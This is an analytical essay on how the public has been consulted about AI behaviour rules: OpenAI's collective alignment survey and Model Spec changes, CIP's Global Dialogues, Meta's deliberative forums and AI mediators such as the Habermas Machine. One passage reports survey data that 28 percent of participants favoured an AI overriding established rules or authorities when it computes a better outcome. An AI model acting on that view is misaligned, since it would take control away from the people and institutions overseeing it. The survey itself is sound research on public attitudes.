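The 80 percent figure does not establish four-fifths approval of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared, and left their disagreements with one another to future research. An average across all participants could hide a rule that most Dutch participants liked and most Kenyan participants disliked,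 and that kind of disagreement matters most for a document with users everywhere.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements between participants and its Model Spec into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and checked whether it brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, then used a model to check them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want the AI to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

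One accepted change concerned political writing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's account of the study, quotes the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it is about. OpenAI calls a change a clarification when it makes existing principles clearer without altering them.

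OpenAI did not adopt two other popular ideas. Many participants wanted the AI to write political messages tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI deferred this until it had done more research and product development. Participants agreed here with OpenAI, which had already said it intended to allow such material in principle.

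OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political messages is good. Someone ranking one letter to one voter has no reason to think about a campaign that sends ten million different letters, and participants were never asked to consider one. This also makes it hard to evaluate the refusal as a response to the public. If OpenAI had explained the risk, many participants might well have agreed, and the company would then have been following their considered opinion instead of overruling them. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

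### Polygyny in Senegal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same study, shows how such methods handle disagreement between cultures. It contains the criteria that participants used to judge responses. For each request, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

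One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. The criteria for the response conflicted. One was that it should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another was that it should include the Islamic context that explains why people there practise and accept polygyny. A third was that it should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

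Hitzig and colleagues kept the whole list in one version of the data. For another, they used a language model and human reviewers to reduce it to at most four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. In the short version, which omits the Islamic context, the response should keep a neutral tone, cite evidence for the economic advantages, mention the effect on gender equality and use simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

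The four remaining criteria would probably produce a decent answer. But participants did not see the criteria others had written, so the person who wanted religion included never had a chance to talk with the person who wanted it left out. They might have agreed fairly quickly that an answer can describe a religious reason without endorsing it. Few people in rural Senegal could have taken part, because the study required participants to read English. In Parekh's procedure, by contrast, people who practise polygamy at least get to defend it.

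Anyone can read the conflicting criteria in the long version and see how participants rated them, which is an advantage over the texts that governments negotiate. UNESCO's members, for example, hid their differences over surveillance in undefined words. In a follow-up study with 982 people, scores based on the criteria predicted which of two new responses a person would prefer a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores are accurate enough to be useful for research, but they would be a poor substitute for asking the person.

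### Culture and amendment in the companies' principles

The first Model Spec, in 2024, gave the model the objective of reflecting well on OpenAI by respecting "social norms and applicable law", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The phrase does not specify whose norms, which differ between Karachi and Copenhagen, for example. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists three general goals, none of which mentions social norms. They are to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's license to operate.

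OpenAI now handles cultural difference mainly by letting users choose. A few hard rules, such as those against helping to build weapons, apply to everyone. A larger set of defaults applies until a user or a business asks for something else. On moral questions, the default is generally to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, though the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. A woman in Karachi who wants advice from within her family's tradition can ask for it. This approach resembles Dallmayr's minimal engagement. Its weakness is that many people never change the defaults, which OpenAI itself calls powerful.

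Local law can also change what users see. For its consumer products, OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behavior because of such laws. If users see these disclosures, they could tell the company's view from a government's.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgment. Where feasible, Claude should act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, and it should be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The first aim is close to Rawls's public reason and also depends on the word "reasonably". In one respect it is closer to the veil of ignorance, because Claude has to imagine the people who might object instead of hearing from them. Claude should also weigh many values, including people's autonomy and their communities and traditions, but the constitution does not rank these two.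 Claude's answer to the woman in Karachi would take her parents seriously, but the constitution does not determine which side it would favor.

The Model Spec is clearer than most negotiated texts about where people may disagree with it. OpenAI wants its rules to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. Taylor expected people with different worldviews to agree on norms more easily than on reasons. OpenAI's experience suggests that stating trade-offs precisely can also help people agree, though colleagues at one company already have much in common.

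Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from different parts of the company approves the final version. Members of the public can send comments, and OpenAI says these have led to many changes, but outsiders have no vote. This is in tension with the Spec's commitment that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behavior is shaped. Anthropic also writes and revises Claude's constitution itself. It said in January 2026 that it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments, and that it would probably keep consulting experts in law, philosophy, theology and other fields. A theologian can improve a draft, but the company chose her as an expert, and her fellow believers may not accept her as their representative.

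Company control has a reasonable defence. The developer is legally responsible for what its product does and knows about misuse that it cannot make public. A thousand survey participants have no mandate from anybody either. These are reasons to let the developer make the final decision, but it should still explain its decisions to the people it consulted.

### Consultation compared with dialogue

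The five questions that distinguish one kind of dialogue from another give these answers for the three exercises.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Democratic Inputs to AI | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened? | Anthropic and CIP | OpenAI, through ten teams | OpenAI |
| Who spoke, and for whom? | 1,002 American adults, for themselves | At least 500 people per team under the grant terms, by varied methods of selection | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, for themselves |
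| What was open to revision? | The constitution of an experimental model | Rules for model behavior, as an experiment | The Model Spec, with the highest-ranking rules least likely to change |
| Who or what decided? | Votes in two opinion groups, after moderation by researchers | Each team's method, without binding OpenAI | OpenAI's internal review |
| How long did it take? | At least 30 votes per person | About three months per team | 5 to 20 requests per person |

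In the first and third exercises, participants could not answer one another. A Polis user can vote against a statement or write a competing one, but she cannot reply to its author, who never learns what she found wrong with it. OpenAI's 2025 participants did not see each other's written criteria. Both exercises collected opinions that people already had or formed on the spot. Some of the grant teams did hold discussions, and several found that participants became more confident that the public could help guide AI. OpenAI sponsored those discussions but did not have to defend its rules in them.

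Votes and ratings are easier to repeat than a conversation, and they are private. A young woman who disagrees with her community's elders about marriage can say so on Polis without facing them, whereas she might stay silent in a meeting. A secret vote therefore largely addresses Okin's worry about older male leaders. However, the elders cannot learn from her vote why she disagrees, and it gives them no reason to reconsider.

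The developers did not enter into dialogue with participants either. OpenAI published its reasons for refusing two popular proposals, which went some way towards the defence that Parekh required of a majority, and further than Anthropic went in 2023. But participants had no opportunity to reply. When 685 of the original participants returned for the follow-up study, OpenAI asked them to rank more responses. It could also have shown them its argument about political targeting and asked whether they accepted it.

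## Forums on AI held across many countries

Two sets of public consultations, one funded by Meta and the other run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), come closest to a worldwide conversation about how AI should behave. Since 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, has paid for forums in which members of the public discuss a question in small groups before they answer it. CIP, Anthropic's partner in 2023, asks people in about 70 countries to respond to one another's statements online. By contrast, most participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's public consultations answered alone.

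### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs its Global Dialogues with two companies. Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, finds the participants, and Remesh provides the website. Participants write an answer in their own words and then vote on other people's answers. *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. In a round partly about whether AI seems conscious, one participant wrote "She understood exactly what I meant", and 34 participants agreed, according to Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director.

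The first pilot had 1,200 participants from 68 countries, who answered forty questions in eight languages. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says the pilot cost 10 to 100 times less than traditional methods, and estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly over $10 million. When asked what he wanted to be true about the future, a young man from a Moroccan city answered in Arabic that companies should stop implanting beliefs in people's minds to serve their own interests. CIP uses automatic translation, so a woman in Brazil could vote on his statement, but, as on Polis, she could not reply to ask which beliefs he meant.

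The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) held rounds of dialogue about every two months in 2025 and has published two different totals for the year. *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work, gives six dialogues and over 10,000 participants, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. The smaller participant total fits better with a round that CIP described to a reader, which had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries.

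That comes to about 14 people per country. If CIP allocated places by population, a round would include about two people from Senegal, too few to show what Senegalese people think. CIP calls the dialogues the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. This may be true, since few others have tried to gather one, but Prolific reaches only people who sign up for online studies, and roughly a quarter of the world's population does not use the internet.

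The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Only 28 percent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome. Many participants therefore seem to think poorly of their politicians but don't want AI to take over. The report also describes a gap between people's trust in AI products and their trust in the companies that make them, so someone who distrusts a company may still follow advice shaped by its behavior principles. Forty-seven percent of participants said chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs, which is not the effect Dallmayr hoped conversation would have.

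CIP found that people in different cultures worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted transparency, explanations and some way to challenge automated decisions. Parekh's complaint about minimum universalism applies here, because nearly everyone can favour transparency and still disagree about what a chatbot should tell a daughter who wants to defy her parents. CIP also reported that preferences on other matters differed by region and culture, and concluded that no single design will suit everybody.

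According to CIP's review, Meta, the Canadian developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The review does not name a rule that any developer changed. CIP's Weval, a system that turns public priorities into tests for AI models, is a more promising way to influence developers. For one test, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging political bias. A developer can run such a test on its next model, whereas after reading a survey report it still has to work out what to do. CIP says Weval's tests influenced model tuning and release planning in 2025, but gives no examples.

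OpenAI has shown interest in the data by hosting the event where CIP announced the winners of a contest to build things from the dataset, and by supplying a moderator and one of the judges. OpenAI and Anthropic acted as "committed audiences" for earlier CIP exercises in 2023 and 2024. They promised to take the public's views into account, but the promise did not require them to change their plans.

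### How deliberative polling works

Meta runs its Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's director, the political scientist James Fishkin, devised deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about a question if people had time to learn about and discuss it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in the October 2023 forum on which principles should guide chatbots.

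1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they would like to take part.
2. The organizers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and put 1,502 in a control group, whose members would answer the surveys without any discussion.
3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
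4. Over a weekend, participants met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if anyone was uncivil. Each group agreed on questions, which experts with competing views answered in larger sessions.
5. Participants filled in the survey again. They did not have to agree on anything, because the result is the change in their individual opinions.

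The forum had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 members of the control group completed both surveys. The control group helps distinguish the effects of the discussion from changes in opinion about AI that may have happened anyway. The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose by 7 percentage points in Brazil and by 16 to 21 points elsewhere.

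### What changed in 2023

The table gives the percentage of participants who took each view before and after the discussions, as Chang and colleagues report them.

| View | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should not use past conversations without telling the user | 43 → 57 | 49 → 62 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 52 |
| Chatbots should be humanlike | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
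| Chatbots should use a person's online activity to personalize answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| Chatbots should draw on the user's national organizations, whatever their human rights records | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
| Chatbots should draw on those organizations unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalize some groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |

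The largest shifts were about 16 points, including increases in American opposition to the secret use of past conversations and in Spanish support for humanlike chatbots. Some of the movement came from people who had been undecided. American support for keeping an entertaining chatbot within its assigned personality rose by almost 16 points, while the share who answered "do not know" fell by 11.

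The last two rows matter most for a document with users everywhere. Before the discussions, Brazilian participants were as likely to accept national organizations without a human rights condition as with one. Afterwards they clearly preferred the condition, which participants in the other three countries had already preferred. This is close to Parekh's pluralist universalism, though Chang and colleagues do not draw the comparison. The wording probably increased support for the condition, because few people like to say they would ignore an organization's human rights record. The proposals also did not specify when a view conflicts with human rights, which governments have argued about since 1948.

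Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could approve rules that conflict. Majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to draw on international organizations even when this contradicted local views. Majorities in all four also wanted chatbots to cite the user's local media and national guidance even when these contradicted the chatbot maker's values. A developer cannot always do both if a government and the World Health Organization disagree about a vaccine. In a negotiation, participants would eventually have had to decide which rule takes priority.

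### Whom the participants met

Chang and colleagues say that participants from each country "deliberated separately in their respective languages", and that readers should treat the forum as four independent deliberations. Brazilians who were happy for a chatbot to use their online activity therefore never discussed this with Germans who found it intrusive. A German who grew up under the East German secret police might have raised an objection the Brazilians had not considered, and they might have explained why the convenience mattered to them. The gap between the two countries on this question narrowed from 37 points to 33.

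Neighbours can also belong to different cultures, but whether they met in the forums depended on chance because the groups were small. About one in fifteen of Germany's residents is Muslim. A sample that matched the population would have included about 26 Muslims, spread over some 45 groups if each had eight to ten members, the size Meta gives for its forums. Many groups would have had no Muslims, and a Muslim participant would usually have been the only one in the group and would have had to represent Islam as well as their own views.

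Meta has reached more countries in other forums. In 2022, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries deliberated about bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual-reality worlds, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The October 2024 forum had 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which gave people outside the rich democracies a much larger part. A year later, Meta took part in an "Industry-Wide Forum" on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, with 503 people in India and the United States. But all 319 participants in a 2025 forum on AI wearables were from the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

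The convener's choice of question can narrow a forum as much as its choice of countries. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), one of the guiding questions for 2024 was how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". It is based on the assumption that they should, and Meta, which earns its money from personalized advertising, has an interest in that assumption. Participants could presumably still oppose particular proposals. A more open question would have been whether people want an agent to approach them unasked at all.

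### What Meta did with the results

Meta says that the forums inform its products and policies, and that it publishes the findings so that other companies and governments can use them. On a page updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds, and credits it to the metaverse forum. It names no change to a chatbot or an AI agent, though it says public input may affect its decisions over a long period.

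Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for deliberation on the grounds that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for adopting it. Meta's forums met the first condition better than OpenAI's 2025 survey, because participants argued with one another and questioned experts. OpenAI met the second better, because it reported which popular proposals it had refused and why. A Spanish participant who changed her mind about humanlike chatbots can read how many others did the same, but Meta has not told her whether it agrees.

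### Disagreement within countries and between them

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, tested whether most disagreement about AI follows national borders. If it did, separate national discussions would keep apart the people who most needed to meet. The study surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, two leaned towards opposite values, and the fourth was balanced between them.

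Most of the sets used two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to parents, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, and the overall pattern looked much the same across them. The researchers could therefore infer little from a person's nationality about which values she wanted in an answer about travel or a wedding toast.

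Zhang and colleagues suspect that the everyday requests explain this similarity. Inglehart and Welzel found large differences between countries using questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, and an argument over an arranged marriage is closer to those topics than to travel tips. The main comparison also leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans did 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Differences in style or translation could explain some of the gap, but the ordinary answer still seems to suit Americans better.

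The researchers gave the same requests to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. This changes the parochialism objection somewhat, because on everyday matters the models seem to reflect one part of each society better than the rest. A churchgoing American may have as much reason to complain as an Indian.

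Developers cannot easily correct this by asking people to compare a model's answers when the answers are all alike. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort from her faith, but she cannot choose that if every answer is secular. Zhang and colleagues therefore told a model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent on average.

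They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so a developer can see where they disagreed. However, participants needed some English to follow the instructions. The researchers also kept politics and human rights out of the requests they prepared, though participants could raise these subjects in their own.

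The survey provides some support for Meta's national forums. If Brazilians differ this much among themselves, a Brazilian group can have a real argument. But an evangelical and an atheist in São Paulo live under the same laws and watch the same elections, so neither is likely to question what both take for granted. They would need someone from another country to do that. Meetings across countries require interpreters or good translation software, so they are more expensive, but they are no longer impractical.

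### Random samples and spokesmen

A random sample can include people no organization represents. In the dispute over *The Satanic Verses*, only a poll showed how many young Muslims supported the fatwa. A deliberative poll of British Muslims would have included them, along with secular women and people who had no interest in the novel. It would also have shown roughly how many people held each view, which a meeting of leaders cannot do.

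Members of a sample can also change their minds more easily than leaders can. A bishop who concedes a point in public may have to explain himself to his church, while a participant in a deliberative poll only has to give a different answer on the second survey. A patron like Vladimir Yakunin has less influence over a sample than over the guest list at Rhodes, although he could still choose the questions.

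The samples so far have been only loosely random. YouGov drew the participants in Meta's 2023 forum from people who had voluntarily joined its panels, and fewer than one in ten of those it first surveyed took part. YouGov weighted the results to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. But this cannot correct for differences in willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots, and people who dislike AI may well be less willing.

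Even a perfect sample of 250 Indians would probably include only one Jain, so sampling serves small minorities badly. A Jain organization doesn't depend on random selection, and it can send someone who has spent years explaining the community's concerns to outsiders.

Spokesmen may also know things that a sample does not. Suppose a Muslim with diabetes asks a chatbot whether an insulin injection breaks his Ramadan fast. A national sample could help decide whether the chatbot should answer according to his religion or refer him to a scholar, but it would make no sense for the sample to vote on what Islamic law requires. A jurist can explain that most contemporary scholars permit the injection, and why some are stricter. She can also reinterpret a rule with some authority, and believers who would ignore a survey might follow her.

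The other advantage of spokesmen is that they remain in their role after the meeting. Maya organizations in Guatemala could hold their government to specific promises for years, but participants in a deliberative poll go home and may never speak to each other again. If Meta ignores their recommendations, none of them has a mandate to complain. CIP plans to return to the same people over time, which would let it track their views but would not by itself give them a way to act together.

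Deliberative polling already has room for both. Its experts answer the groups' questions, and the participants then make up their own minds. In a forum on marriage advice, a religious scholar and a woman who runs a refuge could sit on the same panel and take questions from people who owe nothing to either. The scholar would have to persuade believers and unbelievers outside his own congregation, and the convener would not have to pretend that the scholar speaks for every Muslim.

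Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes that the UN's dialogue in Geneva lay the groundwork for a "Citizens' Track". The track would present findings from existing public dialogues at the sessions and ask the UN's scientific panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes. A government delegate could still claim that his people care more about order than privacy, but other delegates could check the claim against what those people had said in a forum.

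## AI systems as mediators and partners in dialogue

A deliberative poll takes up a participant's weekend, and Meta's forums never put Brazilians and Germans in the same group. An AI system can translate between them and draft a joint statement in seconds, so it might let far more people talk across borders. Its success depends on whether people accept it as a mediator and whether it understands them all equally well.

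### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", and named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British residents, usually in groups of five.

1. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
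2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
3. The system treated the predictions as votes in an election in which every member counted equally. It showed the leading drafts to the members, who then ranked them for themselves.
4. Members privately criticized the winning statement. The system used their criticisms to write revised versions, and the members ranked those too.

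A round took about 15 minutes. Participants never talked to one another, so the machine worked like a mediator who meets each party separately and then proposes terms to all of them.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups and making one member of each the mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine also wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

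The mediation also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. They did not rise in a separate experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions, which suggests that working on a common text caused the increase. But in an exploratory analysis, agreement rose similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent.

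The statements represented dissenters fairly well. They made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. However, a "minority" here means whoever was outnumbered on a yes-or-no question, which could be different people each time. A religious minority that loses on many questions in a row is in a worse position. The researchers had also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiment was unlikely to include a dispute like the one over *The Satanic Verses*.

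### Doubts about agreement by machine

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several criticisms of the Habermas Machine. One critic, Volpe, points out that Habermas did not want people to organize deliberation around reaching consensus, which is what the machine's training rewards. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that its training data, its target and its way of counting votes all contain a particular idea of what deliberation is for. A group divided over whether a chatbot should tell a daughter to obey her parents might unanimously endorse "families should talk openly" without settling what the chatbot should say. Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement can also set out a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account. That is a good answer for an exchange of views, but a developer would still have no rule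 for the chatbot.

Other critics asked why participants liked the statements. In a letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective and misunderstand the choices its designers made. If so, participants endorsed the statements partly because of the machine's reputation.

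AI mediators are not well regarded everywhere. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025) found an "AI penalty". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that people in the experiment were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would help to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This matters most when AI is the topic, because an AI mediator would put off many of the people with the strongest objections to AI.

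A private channel to an AI mediator might help people who are afraid to speak, such as the granddaughters in a meeting of village elders. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this idea with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI reworded the junior's private messages and posted them anonymously, the juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. The atmosphere improved when the AI posted its own counterarguments, which made dissent seem normal. The study concerned an office hierarchy rather than a village, but the seniors' reaction suggests that anonymity can make a speaker's message less persuasive even when it protects her.

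### From five people to a thousand

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method might work with larger groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. The paper presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

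Small minorities might do badly under it. Suppose 30 of the thousand residents are Hindus who want somewhere to cremate their dead. If the organizers seat people at random, about three-quarters of the tables will have no Hindu, and the request could easily disappear when the machine identifies what the tables have in common.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that they consistently under-represented minority views. The Habermas Machine did better by this standard, probably because of its simulated election, which Tessler and colleagues credit with most of its success in winning endorsement. Developers who skip the table discussions and only ask a chatbot for a summary should therefore not expect the same result.

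Faster machines also do not give people more time for dialogue. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would remove the limit on the number of participants, but they would lose the main benefit Dallmayr hoped for, because a debate between their representatives would not change their own horizons.

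### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

AI has helped with at least one dialogue across a much deeper divide than any in the British experiments. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a series of dialogues held from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They could use Hebrew, Arabic or English. Each of the three groups first held its own dialogue, because the organizers thought people needed some trust in the process before a joint one.

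Participants wrote anonymous statements and voted on each other's. One of the two methods for choosing statements ranked each by its support in the group that liked it least. Like the scoring in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, this rewarded agreement across groups. The organizers expected unequal turnout, and this method kept a larger group from deciding the result by size alone. A GPT-4 model condensed the chosen statements, human experts reviewed its wording, and participants voted again. Every joint statement in the final set, which included demands to world leaders, had the support of at least 84 percent of each side.

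This is encouraging, since the participants came from societies at war and still agreed on specific wording. But they were peacebuilders, who already wanted to find common ground. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the AI contributed.

Simulations avoid the risks of testing mediators on real conflicts, but researchers learn less from them. In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play both sides of 1,661 cross-cultural arguments, such as one between a Cypriot and a Singaporean about what makes a good neighbour. They asked six models to pick the moment to step in, and the models were right 11 to 36 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. Most of the six were small or dated from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems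 of 2026 would do. *SoCRATES* (2026), another simulated test, gives the parties different cultural identities but runs every conversation in English.

### An AI partner for Americans and Latin Americans

An AI system can also be the other person in the conversation. Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, recruited 316 people from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots, all based on the open model Llama:

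- One presented the arguments that people in the participant's own country make for and against a policy.
- Another did the same for a different country.
- A control chatbot stubbornly defended one opinion and gave no cultural background.

Participants discussed subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and genetically modified crops for 10 to 15 exchanges, in English, Spanish or Portuguese. They rated the replies with emojis and could attach labels like "respectful" or "culturally unknowledgeable". Before and after the conversation, they filled in a questionnaire that measures intercultural empathy.

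The gain among Americans was indirect. Those who talked to the deliberative chatbot about another country reacted more positively during the conversation, and people who reacted more positively scored higher on empathy. The estimated effect through positive reactions was 0.038 (95 percent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.073), and the estimated effect through satisfaction with the chatbot was 0.053 (standard error 0.021). For Latin Americans, the first effect was 0.013 (interval −0.010 to 0.036) and the second was almost exactly zero.

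These effects are small, and "fosters" in the paper's title is a little strong. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the participants' feelings, so people who were already empathetic may have enjoyed the conversation more. The intervals for the emotional path also overlap, so the two groups may not differ there. They differ more clearly on the path through satisfaction.

Villanueva and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps in the model's knowledge, noting that only about 5 percent of the training data is in languages other than English. Whichever version they used, Latin Americans called the chatbot disrespectful more often than Americans did (coefficient 0.95, p = 0.043), and more often found that it lacked cultural knowledge. A Brazilian said its account of genetically modified crops read like an essay for the national school exam. A Colombian wanted to hear more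 about farmers' incomes.

A less comfortable explanation for the American result may be that Americans can't easily tell when an account of Brazil is superficial, whereas Brazilians notice at once. The conversation could then increase an American's sympathy for Brazilians without improving her understanding of them. Gadamer's reader of Confucius needed someone from the other tradition to correct her, and the chatbot was a poor substitute.

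### How the question changes the culture

Developers who want to fix gaps in a model's cultural knowledge need to measure that knowledge first, and *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) shows why that is difficult. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer 72 survey questions, each with two possible answers, as someone from a given country would. Sometimes it had to pick an option, sometimes to reason first, and sometimes to write freely, for example in an editorial or a radio interview. They then compared its answers with those of real people in that country, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match.

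| Country | Picks an option | Reasons first | Writes freely | Free answers with no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

The differences in similarity are modest, and many of the confidence intervals overlap. The last column shows a larger difference. When picking from set options, the model failed to give a usable answer less than 2 percent of the time, but in free writing it often took no clear side. The similarity scores exclude those answers. So a multiple-choice test can make a model look aligned with Chinese opinion while revealing little about what it would write for a Chinese user.

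Bravansky and colleagues conclude that developers should ask people which values matter for a particular use, such as therapy or teaching, and let users shape how the system interacts with them. They argue that developers should stop treating culture as a fixed set of survey answers to install in a model. Their evidence comes from one model and one task, but the advice fits Parekh's view that a shared value can mean different things in different settings.

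### The mediator's own norms

Suppose a developer trains its model on behavior principles that give weight to an adult's own choices, then uses that model to mediate a dialogue about how it should advise the woman in Karachi. The model's first draft might be "She should decide for herself, after listening to her parents", which sounds like a compromise. A grandmother who thinks families should decide such things together now has to argue against what looks like the middle position. If the group accepts the draft, the developer can cite the result as public support for the principles that helped produce it.

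Circularity can also enter at several other points. The model that predicts rankings may be wrong about people unlike those in its training data, and Tessler and colleagues say this is a particular risk for speakers of non-standard English and other languages. Whoever evaluates the mediator also has to define success. In Lee and colleagues' test, mediation succeeds when a speaker moves towards seeing cultural differences as equally valid alternatives. If a scholar politely maintains that his scripture is God's final word, the mediation would count as a failure, though he may have fully understood the other side.

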